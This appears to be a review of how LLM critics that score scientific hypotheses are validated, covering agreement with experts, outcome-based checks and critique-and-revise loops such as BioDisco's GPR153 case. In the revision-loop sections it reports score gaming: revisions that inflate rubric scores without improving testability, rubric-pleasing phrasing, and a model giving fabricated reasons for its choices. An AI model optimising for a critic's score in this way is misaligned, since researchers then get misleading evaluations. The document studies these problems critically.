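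Baig and colleagues trace the problem to the question. They had told both the researchers and the models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered it, but the models did so anyway. In their written explanations, the models attributed 42% of their predictions on same-question pairs to the question, compared with 5% on the others. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Critics that receive a topic with each hypothesis could have a similar fault, because a hypothesis that repeats the topic's wording would look like a better answer.

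A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 did little written reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. The ten-minute figure fits the paper's schedule of 90 minutes of individual work and 60 minutes of discussion for 15 proposals. More reading time might have prevented some of the misreadings and improved the labels, but the researchers would still have valued different things.

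A model that judges proposals poorly may still be good at research. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and the best model reached the same result as the best human experts with less than half the computation. The model could learn from each experiment before choosing the next, whereas a critic reading a hypothesis gets no such feedback.

### Why the results differ

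Much of the difference between these studies comes from how widely the hypotheses vary in quality, which affects correlations with experts as it does the ICC. Suppose a critic's scores correlate with experts' scores at 0.70 on a mixed set. If the critic's random errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.44 on a shortlist with half the spread in quality and to 0.24 on one with a quarter of the spread.

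Sternlicht and colleagues' critics picked the more novel of two human-written ideas up to 83% of the time, but each pair contrasted a paper that reviewers had praised for originality with one they had criticised. The proposals in *TASTE* were much more alike. A single model wrote about 80 for each question, and model graders removed most of them before any researcher saw them. This filtering probably removed most of the differences that a model could easily detect. Laboratories that filter hypotheses with one critic and rank the rest with another make the second critic's task harder in the same way.

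Averaging experts' scores can also raise the correlation without any improvement in the critic. If the authors in the study by Bao and colleagues were as noisy as conference reviewers, a critic that correlated with one of them at 0.35 would correlate with the average of three at about 0.47, not far from the lowest of the three figures in *IdeaScientist*.

Small samples make very high and very low correlations more likely. With thirteen hypotheses, a critic can get a correlation of 0.97 in one set-up and 0.73 in another even if it is equally good at both. Studies that report the highest correlation among several critics, prompts or dimensions also tend to overstate agreement with experts, because the highest figure is often partly due to chance.

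The choice of experts also affects the result. In the comparison of research questions described earlier, one expert preferred the authors' question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%. A critic would have looked much better if it had been checked against only the second expert.

### Whose judgement a critic should match

Adjusting a critic to agree with one evaluator can make it worse at predicting another. Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' preferences before asking for a verdict. The examples helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others. In their explanations, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such a shortcut may predict the same researcher's next choice, but it would fail with a colleague who likes other techniques.

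Whether a critic should reflect one person's tastes depends on its purpose. A laboratory head who wants a first pass through 500 hypotheses may reasonably want a critic that reflects their own interests. In a comparison of two published systems, though, such a critic would give higher scores to whichever system happened to match that person's tastes. The ratings should then come from several experts who represent the field, and the test should include experts whose ratings were not used to adjust the critic.

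What the experts rate also matters. Bao and colleagues found that highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue AI-generated ideas but rated their novelty, feasibility and probability no differently from other scientists. A critic trained on willingness would therefore depend more on how many highly cited scientists were in the sample than one trained on the separate ratings. Each extra point in the probability rating was associated with a 0.33-point increase in willingness in biology and a 0.27-point increase in social science, so averaging the two fields would give a critic that matches neither exactly.

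When experts disagree because they value different things, their average score can hide the disagreement. If half of them give a risky hypothesis a 5 for significance and half give it a 1, the average is 3, and a critic that returns 3 would appear accurate even though no expert gave that score. Publishing the individual ratings lets readers see such cases.

### A minimum validation procedure

Suppose a laboratory wants a critic to rank hypotheses within a topic by novelty. The following test would be enough to show whether the critic ranks them about as well as another expert. The laboratory would need to repeat the test for each dimension.

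1. Choose 40 topics and take five hypotheses for each from the system the critic will actually score, after any filtering that normally comes first. Adding obviously bad hypotheses would raise the correlation without making the test more relevant.

2. Settle the rubric, the prompt and the critic model on other hypotheses beforehand. If the laboratory tries ten prompts on the 200 test hypotheses and reports the best, the result will be too favourable.

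3. Have three experts rate all 200 independently. They should see the same background papers as the critic, but not its scores or the name of the system that wrote each hypothesis. At ten minutes per hypothesis, this takes each expert about 33 hours. None of them should have written the source papers.

4. Ask for confidence ratings, and let the experts discuss their disagreements only after they have submitted their first scores. Keep both sets. Results for the confident ratings alone are useful, but the main result should include the difficult cases, because the critic will have to score those too.

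5. Within each topic, correlate each expert's scores with the average of the other two, and average the results. Then correlate the critic's scores with the same three averages. Both now have the same target, so no correction is needed. If the experts reach 0.60 and the critic 0.52, the critic falls short by 0.08.

6. Calculate the interval for this difference by resampling whole topics, since hypotheses for the same topic aren't independent. Do the same for pairwise accuracy, counting the critic's ties as half right. Five hypotheses make ten pairs per topic, or 400 in all, but these carry less information than 400 unrelated pairs.

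7. Score the hypotheses by length alone and check how well that predicts the experts' ratings. A critic that does no better than a word count isn't worth running.

8. Decide before seeing the results how large a shortfall is acceptable. A critic that removes the worst half of 500 hypotheses can be less accurate than one that chooses the single hypothesis a laboratory will spend a year testing.

The laboratory should repeat a smaller version of the test when it changes the critic, the prompt or the system that writes the hypotheses. If the experts hardly agree with each other in step 5, the laboratory needs a clearer rubric, raters who know the topic better, or evidence other than opinion. Collecting more scores from critics won't help.

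## Checking scores against what happened later

Experts usually judge a hypothesis before anyone has tested it, so a model that matched their ratings perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Later events are a more independent check, but each reflects only part of the quality being scored.

| Dimension | Later outcome | What the outcome misses |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Someone finds earlier work with the same idea | A failed search doesn't prove that the idea was new |
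| Verifiability | Researchers carry out a test that gives a clear result | Many testable hypotheses never attract funding or interest |
| Significance | Other researchers use or cite the finding | Citations also depend on fame, timing and the size of the field |
| Relevance | None | |

No later outcome naturally measures relevance, because relevance is how well a hypothesis fits the question asked at the time. A hypothesis about heart implants that later helped to explain a kidney disease would be no more relevant to the original question about hearts. The probability that a hypothesis is true, which the four-part rubric omits, can be checked most directly, against the result of a test.

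### Ideas before and after execution

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) collected ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and the rest by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers scored them all as written proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then paid other researchers to carry out a sample of these ideas.

Forty-three researchers each completed one project, 19 on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They chose their preferred topics, and Si and colleagues gave each of them a random idea from those topics without revealing who had written it. The researchers could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 reviews, also without knowing where the ideas came from.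 The table shows the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after execution.

| Dimension | Human ideas | AI ideas | Extra loss for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four dimensions, and fell most on excitement and effectiveness. The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every dimension and ended up lower on all of them, but with only 43 ideas, the final differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

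The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before execution, they often assumed the experiments would succeed, but afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI project's method for making answers more empathetic, for example, did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. The researchers had also replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones in six AI projects, but leaving out those projects didn't change the conclusions.

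The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because the proposed methods stayed the same. The second group of reviewers could count more recent papers as existing work for both sets of ideas, yet the novelty score of the human ideas barely moved. Disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' general impression of the ideas, since changes in novelty correlated at 0.81 with changes in the overall score. The full papers may also have made overlaps with earlier work easier to see.

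Scores given before execution were poor predictors of which individual ideas would do well. For the AI ideas, the correlations between scores before and after execution were −0.02 for novelty, −0.32 for excitement and 0.17 for effectiveness. For the human ideas, they were −0.08, 0.21 and 0.02. These estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.17 correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.54.

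A critic that perfectly predicted ratings of the unexecuted ideas would have put the AI ideas 1.2 points ahead of the human ideas on effectiveness, but after the ideas were executed, the AI ideas scored 0.7 points lower. Training a critic on more ratings of the same kind would make it more precise without correcting this error. To correct it, the training data would need to include ideas that someone has tried. The critics that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings could have the same fault, although results for prompting methods may not carry over to biology.

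### Predicting which of two ideas will work better

Published experiments are an easy source of such data. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, extracted pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The task was to predict which method did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others that people had checked.

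The model saw each pair in both orders, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right both times. Flipping a coin each time would score 25%, while guessing once per pair and keeping that answer would score 50%. Untrained GPT-4.1 with a literature search scored about 51%, and the trained version scored 77%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but whether that is true depends on how often the models chose the same idea in both orders. For example, if GPT-4.1 did so on 70% of pairs, it was right on about 73% of those.

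A model could also do well by remembering the results. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in every test pair to date from after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and they limited the literature search to earlier papers. They also tested whether the system used shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect. They then had a language model propose other features the system might rely on, such as mathematical complexity, and kept 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 69% where it didn't, so the system relied on such features only in part.

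Twenty-five experts, five per topic, judged a harder subset of 45 pairs. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%. The difference is seven pairs and could be due to chance, though the system was scored under a stricter rule because the experts judged each pair only once.

Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas from the execution project, which no model could have seen in training. The system was right on 21 of them (63.6%), with a 95% interval from about 47% to 80%. Each pair matched a new idea with an existing method, so always choosing the existing method, or always the new one, would be a fairer baseline than 50%.

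A much smaller model can learn the same task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language-processing tasks. Under the same both-orders rule, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 25% or less to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. On the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, the best trained version reached 67.5%.

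Leaked knowledge is a greater concern here, because the training and test ideas came from the same years and the results were already public. On a separate test with papers from 2024 onwards in other fields, such as speech synthesis, the best trained version scored only 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both scores are above the 25% expected from coin flips but far below the main result. The drop could come from the unfamiliar fields, the newer papers or both. Leaderboards also compare methods from different papers, which may have used different amounts of computing power, so the better idea doesn't always get the better score. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing methods only within a paper.

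The models' stated reasons were not always sensible. One trained version began to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates.

### Predictions that decide which experiments to run

Newer studies check predictions by running the experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used 2,653 of their own experiments on changes to AI systems, such as a different optimiser or training method. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each change would help. They measured accuracy by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual gains, averaged over five settings:

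| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no past results | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbour average of similar past experiments | 0.56 |
| Ridge regression on past experiments | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 with past results | 0.77 |

Without records of past experiments, the language model did slightly worse on average than two simple statistical methods that used them. With the same records, it did clearly better. In one setting, the weakest of 13 language models with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62). More reasoning helped much less, raising Claude's correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. A laboratory may therefore improve its critic more by supplying its own past results, including failures, than by switching to a newer model.

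The predictions also helped with selection. When Claude picked three of 16 candidates, the gain lost by missing the best one was an average of 58% smaller with the records. These candidates were specific changes to known systems, which are easier to compare than broad hypotheses.

In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a model chose which of 15 candidate programs a research agent should run next. On 20 machine-learning tasks, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 with random choice to 0.711. Letting the model run small pilot experiments before choosing raised the score to 0.729, although the pilots used some of the 24 hours allowed per task. Running every candidate and keeping the best at each step, without counting the extra time, gave 0.748. The model's judgement alone achieved about 42% of this gain over random choice, and judgement with pilots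 about 70%.

### Citations as a measure of significance

Significance usually takes years to become clear, so researchers often count citations instead. *TastyBench* ranked 38 early-2024 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read short descriptions of two papers at a time and chose the more promising project. Rankings built from their choices predicted citations poorly, even when the researchers asked the models directly about citation rate.

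The test did not control for leaked knowledge, and the models had probably seen many of these papers in training. That should have helped them, so it can't explain the poor result. But every paper already had at least 20 citations, which removed the clearest failures and made the ranking harder. *TastyBench* also acknowledges that citations may reflect prestige or access to computing power, and that nobody has measured how well people do on the task.

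Conference decisions are available sooner than citation counts. *Before the Action* (2026) used a critic to compare hypotheses from models with hypotheses taken from papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Hypotheses from accepted papers did better against the models' hypotheses than those from other papers did, although the critic didn't use the acceptance decisions. This is encouraging, but acceptance is also an expert opinion, and it depends partly on a paper's experiments and writing.

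*HindSight* compares a critic's scores for research ideas with a measure based on later papers. Two systems based on Llama 3.3 70B each wrote 100 ideas, supposedly using only knowledge from before June 2023. An idea earned points if it closely resembled a paper from the next 30 months, and more points if that paper was highly cited or appeared at a top conference. The critic gave the two systems almost the same overall score, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. But the system that searched the literature averaged 0.297 on the measure based on later papers, compared with 0.119 for the one that didn't.

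Among the ideas from the system with literature search, the later measure correlated at −0.29 with the critic's novelty scores, −0.22 with its impact scores and 0.25 with its feasibility scores. The negative correlation for novelty is partly a result of the test's design, because a truly unusual idea is less likely to resemble anything published soon afterwards. The negative correlation for impact is more worrying, although it also depends on finding a similar paper.

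The date control in *HindSight* is also flawed because Llama's training data ran until December 2023, six months past the cut-off. The model may therefore have been trained on some of the "future" papers. One of the test's successes matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation paper from August 2023, which falls within those six months.

### Tests with a date cut-off

A sound test of this kind needs both a model whose training data end before the cut-off and a literature search restricted to earlier papers. Ke and colleagues met both conditions when they tested BioDisco on 134 of Qi and colleagues' test pairs, which date from August 2023. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, and limited the search to papers up to December 2022. BioDisco wrote a hypothesis from each pair's background, and Ke and colleagues used embeddings to measure its similarity to the published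 hypothesis.

The median similarity was 0.68, compared with 0.34 between published hypotheses on unrelated topics. This shows that BioDisco stayed on topic, but not that it predicted a discovery. Two hypotheses about the same gene and disease share much of their vocabulary even if they make different claims. "GPR153 increases inflammation after vascular injury" and "GPR153 reduces inflammation after vascular injury" would probably get a high similarity despite contradicting each other.

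A better baseline would keep the topic the same. Researchers could compare the published hypothesis with the background itself, or with a hypothesis from a plain language model. If these similarities also reached 0.68, BioDisco's searching and revising would have added nothing on this measure. The test also doesn't evaluate the critic, because it doesn't measure whether hypotheses with higher scores came closer to the published ones.

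Ke and colleagues' second test avoids part of the problem by checking the direction of the claim. It used 300 pairs of entities, such as a chemical and a gene, whose relationship came from later literature. BioDisco's hypotheses implied the correct direction, positive or negative, for 82% to 90% of pairs, depending on the type. Guessing would be right about half the time if both directions were equally common. The test left out unrelated pairs, so it doesn't show whether BioDisco can recognise them.

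They also object to date cut-off tests in general. These tests count a hypothesis as good only if later research confirms it, but a false hypothesis can also be valuable. A trial showing that remote monitoring doesn't reduce hospital stays could save hospitals a lot of money, yet the hypothesis that it does would count as a failure. These tests also give no credit for a good idea that nobody has tried, and full credit for an obvious next step that several groups were already taking.

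In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) tested critics more directly by having them pick out the published hypothesis from 16 candidates for each of 1,323 papers. GPT-5 ranked it first 16.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a random pick. Ranking the candidates by the probability a smaller model assigned to their wording worked better, at 33.0% on average. The best of 14 combinations of model and method reached 53.1%, but Rajwal and colleagues selected it after seeing the results.

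These results measure how well the models recognized published hypotheses, not how well they judged scientific merit. The models may have seen some of the papers in training, and experiments had not disproved the 15 "incorrect" hypotheses. The best result came from a model with only a billion parameters, which suggests that differences in wording may have revealed which hypothesis was published. GPT-5 also had a different task, which was to identify the most plausible hypotheses rather than the one a paper had proposed.

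### Laboratory results

There is almost no direct evidence on whether a critic's rubric scores predict laboratory results. Ke and colleagues did not test BioDisco's hypotheses in a laboratory. Si and colleagues note that earlier projects, including Google's Co-Scientist, had carried out only one or two AI-generated ideas.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, though it tested predictions of experimental results instead of rubric scores. Its 405 questions cover physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025, a date chosen to limit the chance that models had already seen the results. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%.

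The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they said a result was. A laboratory could therefore act on an expert's confident predictions and test the rest. It could not use these models' confidence in this way, though newer models may do better.

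To find out whether a critic's scores predict success, a laboratory would have to test some low-scoring hypotheses as well as high-scoring ones, and few laboratories would want to pay for that. If the true success rates were 40% for high scores and 20% for low ones, the laboratory would need about 80 experiments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A cheaper option is to use experiments that a laboratory has already run but not published, as Wang and colleagues did with AI systems. The critic would score the hypotheses without seeing the results, and the laboratory would then check whether the successful ones scored higher. The set must include failures, and even then it would cover only hypotheses that someone thought worth testing.

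## Running a critique-and-revise loop

A critique-and-revise loop uses a critic's scores and comments to rewrite a hypothesis, then scores the new version. In outline, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Generate one or more hypotheses.
2. Score each one on every dimension of the rubric.
3. Pick out the weakest dimension.
4. Search for evidence that could help to improve it.
5. Rewrite the hypothesis.
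6. Score the new version with the same rubric.
7. Stop, or go back to step 3.

Systems arrange these steps differently. According to *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), which compares several of them, AI Scientist alternates between proposing ideas and reflecting on them, and can search the literature as it does so. Google's Co-Scientist reviews its hypotheses, ranks them in its tournament and then creates new versions.

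### Choices in designing a loop

The critic can be the model that wrote the hypothesis or a different one. BioDisco uses GPT-4.1 for every role, and *ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 for every role. Using one model is simple to set up, but if it lacks information about an earlier paper, it will miss that paper both when writing and when criticising. A critic from another model family reduces this risk and also reduces self-preference.

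ResearchAgent starts from a published paper and writes a research problem, a method and an experiment. Its 15 critics, all based on the same model, each judge one of these three parts on one criterion. Baek and colleagues had the model write detailed descriptions of the criteria from ten examples that researchers had scored.

Designers must also decide what the reviser receives. A program can use numerical scores to find the weakest dimension and decide when to stop, but a score of 4 for verifiability doesn't show the reviser what is wrong. The critic in Qi and colleagues' multi-agent system returns only comments. In their heart-monitoring example, its feedback included requests for specific outcomes, mechanisms and supporting studies. The next version named hospital stays, quality of life and deaths as outcomes, which made the hypothesis easier to test. It also claimed that studies supported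 the hypothesis but didn't name any, and the critic still approved it.

| | BioDisco | ResearchAgent | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | One, for four dimensions | Fifteen, with one criterion each | One |
| Feedback | Scores with reasons | Reviews by criterion | Comments only |
| Evidence | New searches in each round | Papers and key terms gathered at the start | PubMed search in some versions |
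| Rounds | Up to three | Gains level off after three | One revision in the published example |

New evidence can correct a hypothesis, but the technical terms it adds may also raise a critic's score. ResearchAgent retrieves key terms that often occur alongside those in its starting papers. On a scale from 1 to 5, its research problems averaged 4.52 with these terms and 4.35 without them. With random terms they averaged 4.41, so random terms produced about a third of the gain. For the experiments ResearchAgent designed, random terms produced about two-thirds of the gain. Baek and colleagues suggest that the model ignores most of the irrelevant terms and gets some incidental value from the rest. The scores may also partly reward extra terms whether or not they are relevant. The differences are small, though, and some may be due to chance.

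Three rounds is a common limit. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) uses this limit in a demonstration, and Baek and colleagues found that scores stopped rising after three rounds. A plateau in the scores is a good reason to stop the loop, but the ideas may have stopped improving earlier.

### How BioDisco chooses a revision

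BioDisco writes three initial hypotheses and runs a separate loop for each. After the critic has scored a hypothesis, the reviewer picks a target dimension by the rule described earlier and chooses a source to consult. For low novelty, its instructions recommend searching the knowledge graph (the database of known biological links) and optionally PubMed. For low verifiability, they recommend PubMed, and also the graph if it contains measurable pathways. For low relevance, the reviewer goes back to the background summary. The instructions have no specific advice for significance.

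All these actions supply more information. The reviewer can't recommend deleting a claim, naming a single outcome or choosing a simpler comparison, although those changes are often the best ways to make a hypothesis testable.

BioDisco's refiner, which rewrites the hypothesis, must first state what is missing and how the new information helps. It may leave the hypothesis unchanged if it finds nothing useful. But if the search finds nothing on the weakness itself, the refiner may still use other relevant findings to make "a real, meaningful improvement", so it has plenty of room to add material. BioDisco limits initial hypotheses to 30 words but sets no length limit for refined ones.

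The loop runs for up to three rounds, though users can change this number. It can stop early if the total score passes a threshold, and it can discard hypotheses that keep scoring badly. In the software package, BioDisco's *AI-powered Biomedical Discovery Agent System*, PubMed and the knowledge graph are both off by default, so the basic example generates hypotheses without either source.

### The GPR153 hypothesis, round by round

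The GPR153 hypothesis went through three revisions. Ke and colleagues publish all four versions with their scores:

| Version | Target of the revision | Proteins named besides GPR153 | Novelty | Relevance | Significance | Verifiability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | YAP/TAZ | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| 2 | Novelty | CEBPB, YAP1, EGR1, GSK3B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| 3 | Verifiability | CEBPB, YAP1, EGR1, GSK3B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
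| 4 | Verifiability | CEBPB, YAP1, GSK3B, NRF1, CD7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 19 |

The target for version 4 follows from the reviewer's rule, since verifiability was the only score below 5.

The hypothesis was criticized for lacking mechanistic detail, so in the first revision BioDisco searched the knowledge graph again and the refiner added CEBPB, EGR1 and GSK3B. The novelty and significance scores rose to 5 because the mechanism was more detailed. But a longer list of proteins doesn't make a finding matter more to patients. A link in the graph is also weak support for the new claims. For example, the graph records that CEBPB and GPR153 interact, which is a reason to study CEBPB but doesn't show that it plays a part in injured arteries.

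The second revision was supposed to improve verifiability, but it kept the same proteins and described them as "a complex signalling cascade". It also dropped the word "potentially", which had qualified the roles of EGR1 and GSK3B. The critic again gave verifiability a 4, because the connections were complex and could be hard to test. BioDisco then searched for more papers, and the refiner added NRF1 and CD7 and removed EGR1, but the critic gave the same score for much the same reason.

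The critic correctly identified the hypothesis as too complex, but the loop made it more complex. The simplest fix would have been to remove some of the proteins, which the critic had no way to recommend.

The stopping threshold didn't help either. BioDisco kept revising a hypothesis that scored 19 out of 20, so apparently only a perfect score would have stopped it. Because the critic can't give a 5 if it finds any problem, most hypotheses will probably go through every round.

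### What a laboratory would have to test

The first version claims that the receptor GPR153 acts "via the YAP/TAZ pathway" to promote neointima. Shao and colleagues had already done most of the work needed to test this. They bred mice whose smooth muscle cells lose the receptor when given a drug, tied off a carotid artery, and 28 days later compared their neointima with that of ordinary mice, using 12 or 13 animals per group. YAP and TAZ levels fall without the receptor. A laboratory could test whether the receptor acts through them by restoring both in cells that lack it and checking whether the inflammatory response returns.

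Reducing GPR153 in resting human aortic cells did not significantly change the inflammatory markers that Shao and colleagues measured, but losing it in injured mouse arteries reduced the rise in inflammatory markers. The hypothesis mentions injury only in connection with neointima, and none of the three revisions fixed this, so a laboratory could easily test its claim about inflammatory genes in resting cells and wrongly reject it.

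The last version of the hypothesis is that GPR153 acts through "a CEBPB-mediated network, integrating NRF1 and CD7 interactions with YAP1 and GSK3B". To test it, a laboratory would have to run all the earlier experiments, remove or block each of the five proteins in turn, and test up to ten pairs to see whether the proteins work together. The hypothesis doesn't specify which protein acts first or whether each one strengthens or weakens the response, so it is unclear which results would count against it. If CD7 turned out to have no effect, a supporter could drop it from the network and keep the rest of the hypothesis.

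The last version is also less likely to be true, because more claims have to be true at once. If the first version is correct and each of the four new proteins has an independent 50% chance of playing its proposed role, the chance that all four do is 1 in 16.

One expert in BioDisco's evaluation was more optimistic and suggested activating or inhibiting GPR153 in muscle cells, measuring gene activity, using ChIP-seq to track CEBPB, NRF1 and CD7, and removing genes in mice with injured vessels. These methods are established, but ChIP-seq finds where proteins bind to DNA. CD7 is a protein on the surface of immune cells, so it would need a different test. Activating GPR153 is also difficult because its natural activator is unknown. The last version can therefore be tested in parts, but testing it all would take a research programme, whereas the first could be tested in a single study.

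### What the revisions added in other cases

Ke and colleagues publish the first and last versions of ten hypotheses, five on cardiovascular disease and five on lung cancer. All ten became longer, from an average of 22 words to 37, and every final version exceeded the 30-word limit for initial hypotheses. Nine gained at least one named gene or protein, and the tenth gained a role for gut bacteria.

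Some additions seem to address the rubric more than they change the science. A hypothesis about the gene FDX1 and cholesterol gained the phrase "with experimental validation through gene expression analyses and metabolic profiling", which mentions a test but doesn't predict a result. In the hypothesis that gained gut bacteria, the revision also added the phrase "a novel approach". Without the scores for these cases, we can't tell whether either phrase raised them.

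Revision also changed the meaning of one hypothesis. The first version proposed that the protein PIK3R1 helps reduce levels of CTLA4, a molecule that restrains immune cells. The last version proposed that inhibiting PIK3R1 would help reduce CTLA4 levels, which suggests the opposite role. A laboratory that reads only the final version would not notice the reversal, so a loop should save every version and the reason for each change.

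Other revisions were more useful. One hypothesis began with the broad claim that CTLA4 promotes exhaustion of immune cells in lung tumours. Its last version proposed a cause involving two other proteins and predicted that inhibiting either one would make tumours more sensitive to treatment. The claim is still complicated, but its prediction is definite enough to be proved wrong.

### What nine experts thought

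Ke and colleagues had nine experts, five in cardiovascular medicine and four in immunology, rate the first and last versions of the hypotheses in their field. The experts scored each dimension from 1 to 5 and could skip any question.

Some experts are more generous than others, so Ke and colleagues used a Rasch model, a statistical model that separates a rater's leniency from the quality of what they rate. It treats each rating as the result of a hidden quantity, η:

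η = β + u + v

Here β is the average level for the dimension, u is the expert's leniency, and v is how good the hypothesis is on that dimension. The probability of a score of k or lower is Φ(τₖ − η), where τₖ is the boundary between k and the next score, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the boundary between 4 and 5 is 1.0 and β + v is 0.5. An expert of average leniency (u = 0) gives a 5 about 31% of the time, while one with u = 0.5 gives it 50% of the time. Estimating u keeps the second expert's leniency from inflating the estimates of v.

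The last versions were clearly more novel than the first, but not clearly more verifiable. This matches the GPR153 case and BioDisco's configuration test, in which the full system beat GPT-4.1 alone on novelty but not on verifiability. In the abstract of the version of the paper published at the IJCAI conference in August 2026, Ke and colleagues likewise claim superior novelty and significance but don't mention verifiability.

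The sample is small enough that a moderate gain or loss in verifiability could have gone undetected. Each hypothesis had at most five ratings per dimension, and the ten pairs cover only six topics because all five immunology hypotheses came from the same prompt. The model also assumes that an expert is equally lenient on all four dimensions, but an expert may be strict about laboratory methods and easily impressed by new ideas. The gain in novelty may partly reflect style, because the last versions were longer and more technical.

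Ke and colleagues suggest that novelty and verifiability may inherently conflict, because scientists are less likely to have tested ideas that are hard to test. That may explain part of the result, but in the GPR153 case the hypothesis became harder to test because the loop kept adding proteins. They also warn, citing Goodhart's law, that repeated self-evaluation and refinement could amplify the model's quirks and exaggerate how useful its hypotheses are. They note that their evaluation measures only whether hypotheses seem novel or significant to people and models.

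### Cost and when to stop

Ke and colleagues report the average cost per hypothesis for four versions of the system running on GPT-4.1. Input tokens are the words and word fragments the model reads.

| Version | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent, single pass | 1,393 | $0.004 |
| Multi-agent with tools | 8,113 | $0.017 |
| Multi-agent with revision | 30,263 | $0.019 |
| Full BioDisco, three rounds | 72,828 | $0.071 |

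The full loop costs about 18 times as much as a single pass and takes two to three minutes instead of less than one. For 1,000 hypotheses, it would cost $71 instead of $4. Both amounts are trivial compared with the cost of breeding mice for one experiment. Further rounds can make a hypothesis harder to test without lowering its score, which is a better reason to stop early than saving money.

The GPR153 case suggests a simple stopping rule. The loop keeps a revision only if the score for its target dimension rises and no other score falls. Otherwise, it returns to the previous version and stops. Under this rule, BioDisco would have kept version 2, because novelty rose from 4 to 5, and rejected version 3, because verifiability stayed at 4. It would then have stopped without writing version 4. A limit of three rounds is still useful in case the scores keep rising slowly.

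A single score is too noisy for this rule, so the loop should compare averages over several scorings. The rule also depends on the critic being right. It would accept version 2 because the critic preferred it, even though that version had already gained three proteins with little support.

Before stopping, the loop could make one attempt to fix the problem by cutting. The reviser would receive the critic's reason for the low score and an instruction to remove or narrow claims, without adding any. For GPR153, the result might be:

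*After artery injury, mice whose smooth muscle cells lack GPR153 develop less neointima than ordinary mice, and restoring YAP in those cells removes the difference.*

This version specifies an outcome, a comparison and a direction, and either half could turn out to be false. It would probably score lower for novelty, especially since Shao and colleagues have already confirmed the first half. A loop that keeps only the version with the highest total score might therefore discard it in favour of the five-protein network. To prevent this, the system should save both versions and let a scientist who would run the experiment choose between them.

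## Testing whether revision improved the hypothesis or only its score

Scores from the critic that guides the revisions can't show whether those revisions improved the hypothesis. If a loop keeps a new version only when its score rises, the final score can't be lower than the first, even if the hypothesis got worse. If a critic's scores for equally good versions vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, three revisions that change nothing important will still raise the score by about 0.5 points on average, because the loop keeps the highest of four scores. Averaging repeated scores for each version reduces only this random part of the inflation.

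### Choosing the best of ten

The simplest case involves no revision. A model writes ten hypotheses on a topic, and the critic picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores correlate with true quality at 0.35, about the highest correlation with scientists' ratings that Bao and colleagues found for any critic. Measure scores and quality in standard deviations from their averages. If both follow bell-shaped distributions, then

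expected quality = correlation × score

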